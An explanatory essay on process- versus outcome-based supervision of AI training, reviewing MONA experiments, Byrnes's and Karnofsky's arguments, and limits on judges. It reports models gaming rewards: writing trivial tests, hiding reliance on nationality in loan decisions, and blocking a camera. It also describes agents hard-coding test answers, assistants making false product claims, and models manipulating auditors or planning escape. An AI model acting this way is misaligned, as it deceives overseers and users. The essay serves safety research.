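| Write tests, then code | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2 | wrote trivial tests and bad code | wrote better code |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2 | used nationality | did not use nationality |
| Push a box into a hole watched by a camera | a table of values for each position | up to 50 | blocked the camera | pushed in one box |

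For the coding task, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 Python problems and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Another language model rated whether each test the trained model wrote was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote ten identical tests for a sorting function, each using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on held-out tests.

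These step labels didn't prevent gaming, though better ones might have. The researchers deliberately left coverage out of the rating and gave the rating a tenth of the code reward's weight. If they had rated coverage and given it enough weight, ordinary training might also have favoured thorough tests. They had told the model to program badly, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

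In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that referred to nationality.

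The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply, so its decisions must have depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change made no difference. Both results held across five random seeds.

The monitor's ratings had little effect on either result. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. A model learns little from a rating that hardly varies, so the two methods probably differed here because only ordinary training let the reward for the decision shape the summary.

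The third environment is a simulated four-by-four grid in which an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both in and collect two rewards. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. An agent trained one step at a time did the intended task, while one trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera.

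They then added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable judge. The agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without gaming. Longer horizons were also safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. A developer can't easily use that fact, because nobody knows in advance how many steps an undiscovered hack will need.

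MONA might have avoided the hack only because the agent never tried it. To test this, the researchers switched to a neural network agent and started with one that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA stopped it from doing so.

### When rollouts supplied the approval

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a label derived from outcomes. In the loan task, they replaced the judge's rating of each summary with the reward from a rollout, in which a frozen model read the summary and made a decision. They still trained the summarising model one step at a time, but its decisions again came to depend on nationality.

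A decision-maker given a summary without information about nationality can average a reward of at most about 0.4, while one given a summary that conveys it can approach 1. The rollout label is therefore higher for the second summary, which is correct if the question is which summary leads to more reward. But the reward counts agreement with biased decisions as success, and more rollouts would not change that.

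Training one step at a time doesn't help, because the label already includes the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward that the best policy would go on to earn, MONA produces a policy that maximises total reward. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well, but the proof doesn't depend on the reward being a good one. If the highest-scoring policy games the reward, MONA with that approval will learn to game it too.

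Freezing the model that completes the rollouts removes one opportunity for gaming, since the summarising model can't coordinate with a later version of itself that is learning alongside it. It can still learn which summaries influence the frozen model. Ordinary training seems to have begun in the same way, because early on a frozen model could use the trained model's summaries nearly as well as the trained model could. Later the trained model's advantage grew, which suggests it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

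Approval based on outcomes isn't always harmful. In the camera task, the researchers calculated approval from the future reward of a policy that behaved as intended, and that reward subtracted a point for a second box. This approval had no flaw for the agent to exploit. But a developer who could measure the intended result that well could train on it directly and would have little need for MONA.

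Approval can also import a flaw from the outcome measure without using any observed outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval, from safest to least safe:

| How the judge forms the approval | How gaming could return |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the judge finished the task | the judge could misjudge the step |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the model continues | the judge could misjudge the step or the model |
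| Relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | the forecaster could foresee a successful hack and report only a high expected reward |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | the step could nudge the judge into completing a hack |
| Lets the model finish in a simulator | the model could game anything the simulator reproduces |
| Uses the result of the real run | the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

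Traders in the prediction market might notice that a loan summary conveys nationality, correctly forecast a high reward, and never tell the judge why. A skilled forecaster of a flawed score can therefore be a worse source of approval than a less skilled judge who asks whether the summary is fair.

### Gaming within a step

MONA does not prevent gaming that needs only one step. In the coding task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, although a penalty for long programs discouraged this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes modern agents that often hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work, sometimes after being told not to.

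A model can also win approval by persuading the judge. The incentive theorem allows for this, because a MONA model can have an incentive to influence approval. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, describes a very similar scheme in which auditors rate some proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and training then adjusts only what the model did since its previous step. Byrnes accepts that this teaches a model to make its proposals look better than they are, and expects its explanations to grow more elaborate and eventually become manipulative. Byrnes still thinks this is much less dangerous than a model learning to manipulate auditors into helping it escape, but remains worried about what the model learns during its unobserved thinking.

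*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that a tired overseer may approve any plan with a fluent rationale. If developers treat those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this.

A model can earn good step ratings without finishing its task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes training video-editing agents on both outcomes and a judge's ratings of each turn. After 30 updates, the ratings kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent still gathered evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a final result. The researchers solved this by reducing the weight on the ratings to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained only on outcomes.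 On another type, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for the outcome-only agent.

This wasn't a test of MONA, and the remedy depends on having an outcome measure good enough to return to. The remedy would not help in the hospital case, where the outcome measure rewards using the forbidden billing records.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes a different remedy, for actions that tamper with their own ratings. The agent carries out one action while the trainer asks for approval of another, sampled separately. If the action carried out corrupts the feedback, the benefit goes to whichever action the trainer asked about. But a misleading proposal can still deceive the judge who reads it, even if the agent never carries it out.

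### An attempt to learn the approval

The original experiments used small tasks chosen because agents trained in the ordinary way would game them. They don't show how MONA would perform on long tasks with language models. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, partly because it may rule out good strategies that judges can't foresee.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the original team's released results for its neural-network agents to confirm, without repeating the training, that ordinary training led to gaming 91.5% of the time and MONA never did. Heath also ran new experiments on the camera task, replacing the exact approval with estimates from two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that a step belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. The difference between the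 two estimates served as the approval.

| | Gaming | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom accomplishes anything has few chances to hack the reward. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly used a single random seed. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the hacking. The classifiers also had to learn to recognise hacking, which weakens the comparison with MONA, whose main promised benefit is that it works even when nobody can recognise a hack.

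### The case for showing judges the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give nearly the opposite advice. They argue that a rating given before the consequences are known depends on what the judge expects to happen, and that a model can influence those expectations. For example, a shopping assistant could falsely claim that a television has 8K resolution, and the customer would rate the assistant highly before discovering the truth.

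Their method simulates what happens after the conversation and shows the result to the judge before asking for a rating. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the assistant can't improve its rating by creating false hopes, as long as the simulation's errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter language model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model simulated the customer during training. They recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. A purchase that did not meet the shopper's stated requirement had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. A suitable purchase had a utility of up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

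| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. MONA wouldn't have solved this problem, because a false claim about a television can win approval in a single step.

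Farquhar and colleagues reply that showing judges the outcome encourages multi-step gaming, and cite their rollout experiment. They would keep foresight approval and help judges detect false claims in other ways. But the flaw in the shop experiment was the customer's wrong forecast, while the outcome measure, whether the television met the requirement, was good. In the loan task, the outcome measure was at fault because it rewarded discrimination. Seeing the consequences corrects a judge's false beliefs about the facts, but it can mislead a judge who takes a high score as proof of a good method.

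A judge who sees the consequences doesn't have to base a rating on them. Someone who learns that the meeting with Dana went well can still give a low rating to reading Dana's email, and that label would be independent of the outcome. The risk of outcome-derived labels is greatest when judges can't follow a step and rate it by its result instead. A trainer could ask for two ratings, one beforehand on whether the method is acceptable and one afterwards on whether the model's factual claims were true. Neither group tested that combination.

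## Why the line between process and outcome depends on the task description

A judge can rate a method separately from its result only after someone has decided what the result is. Suppose a model has to add the odd numbers from 1 to 99 and writes:

1. 1 + 3 = 4 = 2², and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 = 3².
2. So the first n odd numbers always add up to n².
3. There are 50 odd numbers from 1 to 99, so the sum is 50² = 2500.

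The answer is right, but line 2 jumps from two cases to a general rule. The rule is true, though the model hasn't given a reason to believe it. A second model gives a valid argument by pairing 1 with 99, 3 with 97 and so on, to get 25 pairs that each add up to 100.

A teacher could set this problem in at least three ways. The last one below requires induction, which means proving a rule for the first case and then showing that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next.

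| Task | Final result | "Line 2 has no proof" | "The second model used pairing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer | 2500 | process | process |
| Give a proof | the whole argument | outcome | process |
| Give a proof by induction only | the whole argument | outcome | outcome |

If the task is to give the answer, a teacher who faults line 2 is criticising the route to a correct result. If the task is to give a proof, the same criticism means the model hasn't produced what the teacher asked for.

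In PRIME, Wang and colleagues had experts give each solution two labels. One recorded whether the final answer matched the reference, and the other, an "overall" label, also required a sound derivation. Counting soundness as part of the outcome didn't make it easier to judge. CompassVerifier-32B, a model built to check answers, agreed with 88.7% of the experts' answer labels but only 73.3% of their overall labels. For GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, the figures were 90.2% and 88.1%.

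The task description also affects whether a step label is independent of outcomes. If only the answer counts, unlimited rollouts can't distinguish the unproved line 2 from a proved version that leads to 2500 just as often. If the whole proof counts, any run that leaves the gap unfilled fails, so rollouts would reveal a difference, but only because someone had already judged the finished proofs.

### How a path becomes a final state

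In reinforcement learning, a state is a description of the current situation. Most theory assumes that rewards are *Markovian*, meaning they depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) drops this assumption and defines rewards on whole sequences of states.

Let F(s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>T</sub>) be any score of a path. Now redefine the state at time t as the complete record so far:

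h<sub>t</sub> = (s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>t</sub>)

The score is then F(h<sub>T</sub>), which depends only on the final state. A total of step labels also depends only on the final state, because the final record contains everything each label was based on.

A trainer often doesn't need a full record. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) gives the example of rewarding an agent only the first time it reaches a goal, which takes one extra bit of memory. For more complicated rules, *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) adds an automaton, a device that moves among a fixed number of memory states as events occur.

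Suppose the hospital now lets its model open a patient's billing records, but only after the patient consents. An automaton with three memory states can track the rule:

| Step | Run A | Memory | Run B | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | no consent | | no consent |
| 1 | gets consent | consent | opens the records | violation |
| 2 | opens the records | consent | gets consent | violation |
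| 3 | predicts a 30% risk of return | consent | predicts a 30% risk of return | violation |

Without the memory, both runs end in the same state, with consent on file, the records open and a prediction of 30%, so any score of that state is the same for both. Adding the memory makes the final states differ, and the trainer can then subtract a penalty whenever the last entry is "violation".

*Reward Machines* (2020) points out that this device can't count without an upper bound, because its memory is fixed. It therefore couldn't enforce a rule that the model must never have opened more records than patients have approved. A complete history of the task could, and a language model usually has one already, since its state is the text so far.

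The conversion also works in reverse. Writing the final answer is the last step of a run, so an outcome reward is a label on that step.

Moving a score to the final state doesn't change which policy earns the most in total, provided the policy can also use the history, but it can change what a model learns. Suppose a model loses 1 point for opening the records before asking for consent. Ordinary training favours the same policy whether the trainer deducts the point at step 1 or after step 3, because each run's total is the same. MONA trains each step only on that step's own reward. If the trainer deducts the point after step 3, the penalty affects only how the model learns to make the prediction, and nothing discourages the model from opening the records too early at step 1.

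### How large a step is

Even after defining the result, a trainer still has to decide where each step ends. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the model receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could take into account. They mention a turn of dialogue and a single web server request as natural steps. But one turn can contain a sentence or an entire program.

Suppose a 20-line proof has one invalid line. A grader could judge the proof as a whole, in five-line sections, or line by line, and mark a section valid only if all its lines are valid.

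| Size of step | Valid steps | Average label | Product of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five lines | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| One line | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0 |

The average of the step labels depends heavily on where the grader divides the proof into steps, but their product stays the same. If the grader treats the whole proof as one step, that step's label is also the outcome label for the task "give a proof".

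Step size also affects gaming. If the trainer in MONA's coding task had treated the tests and the program as one step, that step's reward would have included the share of tests passed, and MONA would have taught the model to write trivial tests.

Farquhar and colleagues advise trainers to use the largest step that their judges can evaluate accurately and that is safely smaller than one in which the model could do unacceptable harm. They think this limit could be tight for a system far more capable than people, though nobody knows how tight. But they also suspect that a series of very small steps, each responding to what happened before, is harder to evaluate than one step of the same total length.

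### Byrnes's objection

Every step contains some work that the judge doesn't see. In July 2023, Byrnes built an objection on this fact in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. The example is a model asked to find a cheaper way to make LiDAR, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. The model thinks, prints a step such as listing the technical approaches, thinks again and prints the next step. People audit some of the printed steps, which seem to show what the model is doing. The objection can be set out like this:

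1. The auditors see and rate only the printed steps.
2. Before each printed step, the model does some thinking that nobody sees.
3. Training favours whatever thinking leads to highly rated steps.
4. Each printed step is therefore the outcome of an unseen process.
5. A good printed step doesn't reveal what the thinking was about. The model might have spent the time planning to escape onto the internet.
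6. Calling the system "process-based" therefore expresses a hope that the printed steps are the only process that matters, and not a plan for making that true.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the setup, and premise 3 applies to any training by reward. Premise 4 follows from these and repeats the step-size problem, because what looks like process at one scale is an outcome at a finer scale.

Premise 5 is only that hidden planning is possible, not that it is likely. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives an example of the more general point that readable structure can mislead. MuZero, a program that plays board games, has a component that seems to model how the game works. But its designers trained all its components together to earn reward, so that component need not represent the game in a way anyone could interpret. Written reasoning helps only if it affects what the model does, and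 some of the small models that Yu and colleagues tested gave almost the same answers without it.

Whether the conclusion in 6 is damaging depends on the plan. Byrnes first raised the objection against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, and later said he had misunderstood the proposal.

### Two versions of the proposal

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, proposes that developers train a model to write a plan for achieving a goal that people find convincing, instead of training it to achieve the goal. The trainer rewards the plan for making sense, whether or not it would work. This changes the task description, because the plan is now the result and the reader's approval is an outcome reward for it. The benefit is that the model can raise its reward only by influencing the person who reads the plan, which gives it far fewer options than it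 would have if it were rewarded for events in the outside world.

This version doesn't require anyone to understand how the model arrived at the plan. As Byrnes describes it, a model could think unobserved for five hours and then propose sending an email, and this would still count as process-based supervision if the model had no contact with people or the internet during that time.

Ought also hoped to limit both uninterpretable computation and the uninterpretable information that passes between components. It argued that a model is less likely to hide extensive knowledge from people when its computation and memory are limited.

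| | Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes describes it | Ought's version |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen thinking | hours, if the model is isolated | as little as possible |
| Intended protection | training never rewards a step for its real consequences | people understand what each component does |
| Typical step | a proposal to act in the world | a small task that makes sense alone |

The objection barely weakens Karnofsky's version, and Byrnes came to agree that this version solves a specific problem. Without it, a model might make a small, unnoticed grab for money or influence, do better at its task as a result, and learn from the reward to make larger ones. Rating proposals before anyone carries them out prevents this, whatever the model was thinking. But it doesn't resolve Byrnes's other worry that hours of unseen thinking would train a model to plan, invent strategies and predict its auditors, abilities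 it could later use for its own aims.

Hidden work is a bigger problem for Ought's version, because Ought promises understanding, and approving a readable step after five hours of hidden work gives people little idea of how the step came about. Ought had already accepted part of this point, writing that neural networks are always partly outcome-based because training keeps whatever internal calculations make the whole network work well. Limiting the hidden work would then reduce the problem without removing it, but nobody has shown how much hidden work is too much. Byrnes would worry more about a model that thinks for an hour with a large scratchpad than about one that makes a single pass through GPT-4 to choose its next token, but can't say where between them the worry should begin.

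The objection refutes the claim that approving a model's printed steps shows how the model thinks, but it does not refute a claim about when the judge gives the rating.

### Two tests of a label

Two tests might separate process labels from outcome labels however the task is described. The *same-result test* checks whether the label could differ between two runs with the same final result. The *later-events test* checks whether the label would change if events after the step, including rollouts, had gone differently.

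| Label | Process if the result is | Outcome if the result is | Depends on later events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This line of the proof is invalid | the answer | the whole proof | no |
| This part of the program passes its unit tests | the finished program | that part | no |
| The agent checked the customer's identity before changing a booking | the booking | a record of the whole conversation | no |
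| The agent corrected its own mistake | the booking | a record of the whole conversation | yes |
| The model opened protected data | the prediction | the prediction and a log of what the model opened | no |
| The model used protected data | the prediction | the prediction and a record of how the model made it | yes |

The middle columns apply the same-result test, and every label switches between process and outcome when the trainer redefines the result. The test also admits labels that contain no information beyond outcomes. For example, two runs can both end at 2500 even if one goes through a step with a 0.9 probability of success and the other through a step with a 0.4 probability. A success-probability label therefore passes the test, although the outcomes of unlimited rollouts would determine it.

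The later-events test does better, because changing the task description doesn't change the order of events. Its results can still change if the trainer moves the step boundaries, since what came after a small step may fall inside a larger one. A trainer can avoid this by picking a moment instead of a step, such as the moment before the model opens a file, and asking whether the label depends on anything after it.

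Some of the "no" entries in the table need qualification. For example, a line in a proof may rely on a lemma that the writer promises to prove later. If a grader reads on before marking the line, the label will depend on later text. Putting the lemma and its proof before the line removes this dependence.

A unit test checks one part of a program by running it after the model has written it, so in that sense the label depends on a later event. But if the test runs only code that already exists, nothing the model writes next can change the result. A test that runs the same part inside the finished program could fail because of a later mistake elsewhere. The trainer therefore has to say whether a step's immediate effects count as later events. MONA treats them as part of the step's own reward.

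A rubric that scores an agent's conduct can mix process and outcome labels. For example, once the agent changes a customer's booking, a judge can already tell whether it checked the customer's identity first, but the judge needs to see later steps to tell whether it corrected a mistake. If the judge fills in the rubric after the run and averages the items into a single number, the score looks like an outcome reward and hides this difference.

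The hospital's rule raises a similar issue because it could forbid either opening billing records or using them. A model breaks a ban on opening records as soon as it opens one, even if it then ignores the contents. But in MONA's loan task, only the model's later decisions revealed that it had used nationality. A hospital that wants to enforce its rule before the model makes a prediction should therefore forbid opening the records.

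A label that doesn't depend on later events isn't necessarily safe or independent of outcomes. A perfect forecast of a step's chance of success wouldn't depend on later events, but it would add no information to unlimited rollouts. A program's score on trivial tests that the model had written for it earlier wouldn't depend on later events either, but it wouldn't be a safe label.

### Convention, degree or fact

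The labels "process" and "outcome" are a matter of convention, since line 2 of the argument about odd numbers is neither until someone sets the task. This weakens an objection that a reader posted under Ought's essay, that people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better instead of working out complex processes. If the specified outcome is a proof by induction, checking it means checking its steps. But the distinction is more than convention, because applying the same penalty at step 1 instead of after step 3 changes the behavior that MONA trains.

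The distinction between process and outcome is more a matter of degree for whole systems than for single labels. Ought puts systems on a spectrum and describes several in the middle, such as a business adviser that imitates decisions that looked good to people beforehand but uses predicted long-term results to choose among those that looked about equally good. A trainer could rely on such predictions a little or a lot, just as a model could do more or less unseen thinking between steps. Whether the label "opened the billing records" depends on later events isn't a matter of degree in the same way.

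The most defensible position is that the distinction is real once the trainer has specified the result, the boundaries between steps and what the judge may see. Both tests then have definite answers. For example, two hospitals might both say they supervise process, but one rates a model's requests for data before granting them, while the other rates them after seeing how accurate the model's predictions are. At the second hospital, but not the first, a request for a forbidden source could get a better rating because the source improved the predictions.

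## Whether judging steps limits a model to methods its judges understand

A judge who rates a step before seeing its result may mark down a good idea because it looks like a mistake. If the model is trained on that rating, it learns to avoid the idea. Some critics conclude that a model trained on step judgments can never get much better than its judges, but step labels differ in the abilities they require from a judge, and some require very little.

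### What a judge has to be able to do

The usual proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° starts by drawing a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side. Suppose a model writes this step for a judge who has never seen the proof. Three different limits might apply:

| Limit | The model can take only steps that the judge | Can the model draw the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Production | could have produced | only if the judge would have thought of it |
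| Recognition | can recognise as good on reading them | yes, if "good" means valid, because such a line always exists |
| Prediction | can predict will work | only if the judge sees what the line is for |

A label imposes the production limit if it rewards only steps that match a person's own solution. The step reward in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* came close to this by comparing calculations with a reference solution. Validity labels and labels for whether a method is permitted impose the recognition limit. Foresight approval imposes the prediction limit, because the judge has to predict how useful a step will be before anyone sees where it leads. Rollout labels impose none of the three. If the policy often completes the proof after drawing the line, the line scores well even if no person could explain why.

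A model limited to steps its judges can recognize as valid still has a lot of freedom. Validity labels require a judge to understand each step but not the whole method, and someone who can follow every line of a 500-page proof may still have no idea why it works. The labels also don't determine which of many valid steps a model should take, so a trainer normally adds an outcome reward, which can favour methods the judge would never have predicted.

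### Move 37

The best-known example of a good step that looked bad comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Farquhar and colleagues recount that top players at first thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a blunder, but understood after the game that it was brilliant.

A referee who only checked whether moves were legal would have allowed Move 37. Experts could recognise its strength after seeing the rest of the game. But if AlphaGo had trained only on ratings that experts gave moves beforehand, it would have learned not to play Move 37. The move is therefore good evidence that a model is limited when judges must predict whether a step will help, but not that every kind of step judgment limits it.

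Farquhar and colleagues concede that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA, which trains each step only on its immediate reward and a judge's forward-looking approval. They say MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They compare the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. MONA is meant to keep a model within that area, whereas ordinary training can lead it outside. Better-equipped judges can widen the area.

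### An auditor who hasn't worked on the project

Byrnes expects judging steps to hold a model back on far more than the occasional brilliant move. In one of his examples, a model designing an aeroplane proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be just what the project needs, but an auditor would have to understand the design so far, and a good deal of metallurgy, to know that. Unlike the auditor, the model has picked up that context by doing the work.

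The auditor must also do more than confirm that the email is reasonable. Training rewards the model only for how good its next step looks, so a useless proposal earns the same reward as a useful one if it looks as good. Byrnes argues that the auditor must therefore be able to pick out the one useful proposal from a thousand, or a million, that resemble it.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is useful, and the auditor always approves it but also approves 1% of the others. About 11 proposals then pass, and a model choosing among them at random would pick the useful one about 9% of the time. To raise that to 50%, the auditor would have to approve no more than about one in a thousand of the useless proposals. Byrnes thinks audits that good would take almost as much work as redoing the project.

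Some steps also depend on information that only the model has. In another example, a model working on laser sensors reports that it is unsure about a safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The purchase makes sense only if the model really is unsure. An auditor who can't inspect what the model knows can only reward requests that seem likely to help, and the model can learn to claim uncertainty it doesn't have.

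Byrnes concludes that a very capable model trained this way might achieve nothing significant. That seems too strong for language models, which are trained on a great deal of competent engineering before this training begins, so their proposals are likely to be useful far more often than one time in a thousand. Byrnes allows that his argument may not apply to language models. In 2023 he also thought that this training might not make the systems of the day less capable, and might even make them more so, because they weren't very good at working things out for themselves. That exception is harder to defend now that models solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

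The aeroplane example also applies only if the judge has to choose the direction of the work. If an outcome reward sets the direction and the judge only checks whether each step is sound and permitted, nobody has to compare the email with a thousand alternatives.

### A ceiling on performance

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the broadest version of the objection. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they criticise ratings that people give without measuring an action's consequences, which they call "human prejudgement". They argue that relying on such ratings usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a model can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. In an April 2026 interview with WIRED, Silver again argued that models need to learn from their own experience, according to *The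 Shape of the Ask*.

Silver and Sutton prefer rewards that measure what happens. For example, an expert might judge a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, but a person who has eaten the cake can report whether it was good. They also imagine a model trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People got past such explanations by testing hypotheses, but a model rewarded only for satisfying the experts of the time would have earned no extra reward for doing so.

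Their argument supports the prediction limit. But they also claim that agents trained on human judgments can't exceed existing human knowledge, which doesn't follow, because a rater can recognise a good idea that nobody has had before. Experts 5,000 years ago might have rejected a new theory of the planets, but they could probably have followed a new way of dividing up a field.

Measuring consequences can also go wrong, because a model can exploit a bad measure. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count. A user who wants to get fitter might start with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then correct it if the results were disappointing. People would still make judgments, but about results instead of steps. Silver and Sutton concede that systems trained this way may be harder to interpret, and that models pursuing long-term goals on their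 own would give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

### How a model can outperform its judge

Checking an idea is often much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. Farquhar and colleagues say that plans, too, are easier to evaluate than to generate and carry out. This reply is strongest when judges can see a step's merits in the step itself. But recognizing in advance that Move 37 was good would have taken much the same insight as finding it.

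Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a model can do better than an expert even if its approval depends on the expert's own level of skill. Let V<sub>π</sub>(s) be the average total reward that an expert earns from situation s. Suppose the approval for each step equals the average reward the expert would go on to earn after it. Then in every situation

V<sub>MONA</sub>(s) ≥ V<sub>π</sub>(s)

Suppose a Go expert could make any of three moves:

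| Move | Chance of winning if the expert plays on | Chance of winning with the best possible play |
|---|---|---|
| A, the expert's usual choice | 50% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 80% |

A model that imitated the expert would play A and win half the time. A model trained with MONA would play B and win at least 60% of the time, since it could improve on the expert's later moves in the same way. Ordinary training on wins could eventually lead a model to play C, which works only if the player continues better than the expert can, but this kind of approval ranks C last.

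The theorem assumes the approval is accurate. But an expert who usually plays A presumably thinks A is the best move, so accurate approval requires someone to judge the moves more carefully than the expert does during a game. Extra time and help could make that possible. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that judges could use tournaments or even whole research projects, because training, unlike live use, can wait for an answer. The model could also explain each step before the judge rates it, though this gives it more opportunity to win approval by persuasion.

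With enough help, judges might have approved Move 37. But if the help were a Go program that played out the position thousands of times, their approval would amount to a rollout label. That would be harmless in Go, where winning is the goal. In MONA's loan task, however, rollouts brought back the discrimination the method was supposed to prevent. Help can safely raise the prediction limit only as far as it improves the judges' own understanding of the step.

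A trainer could instead relax the limit by lengthening the training horizon, though a long horizon led to gaming in MONA's camera task. A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns the best possible total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Proofs that a program can check

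The proof checker Lean checks every step of a formal proof without having to predict anything. It accepts only steps it can verify, but it doesn't favour familiar methods, because it applies the same rules to a textbook argument and to one that no person has ever seen.

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which pairs the numbers on two lines continuously in both directions. The pairing isn't smooth in reverse, because the graph of the cube root is vertical at zero. To refute the conjecture, the model had to find a space that matches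 the sphere continuously but has no pairing with it that is smooth in both directions. Lean accepted a proof that such a space exists, with no steps left unproved.

A model can therefore reach results that no person had reached even when every step is checked. The case is weaker evidence about unfamiliar methods, because the model's papers also contain a second proof that builds on human work. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that this second proof follows a research programme that Morrison helped to develop and uses lasagna modules, which Morrison defined with two colleagues. The proof in Lean is instead based on counting mathematical objects called monopoles.

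When Morrison wrote, nobody had formalised the lasagna argument in Lean, and mathematicians had made only a "tiny start" on formalising the theory behind it. Lean can't check the argument until someone finishes that work. This may happen soon, since Morrison has started a project to write the missing proof and has invited people to use their AI systems on it.

These results also don't show that training on step labels led to the discoveries. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments for an earlier set of results, and people prepared the manuscripts with its help. The model translated each argument into Lean only after that, so the checker confirmed discoveries the model had already made.

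AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, is better evidence about training. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. They say it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, and they cite it as an example of a system that has moved beyond human data. Since a program checked every step of its proofs, the limit they describe must come from relying on human forecasts rather than from checking steps.

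Formal proof is an unusually easy case because a finished proof succeeds only if every step is valid, so the step labels and the outcome can never favour different methods. Aeroplane design has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and a step that is permissible and free of mistakes may still lead to a bad aeroplane.

Even in mathematics, a person has to understand the question, because Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended conjecture. As the company noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a mistake in translating the conjecture produces a true theorem about something else, with no error message. The human judge no longer needs to follow the method, but still needs to know exactly what the model has proved.

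### Correct but not understood

A proof can pass every check and still give its readers very little understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses one of the ten earlier OpenAI results. The paper presenting that result covers routine setup at length, then introduces what Yuen considers the crucial idea deep in the text, as if it were obvious. Yuen acknowledges that a Lean proof exists but adds that it "doesn't give me any understanding."

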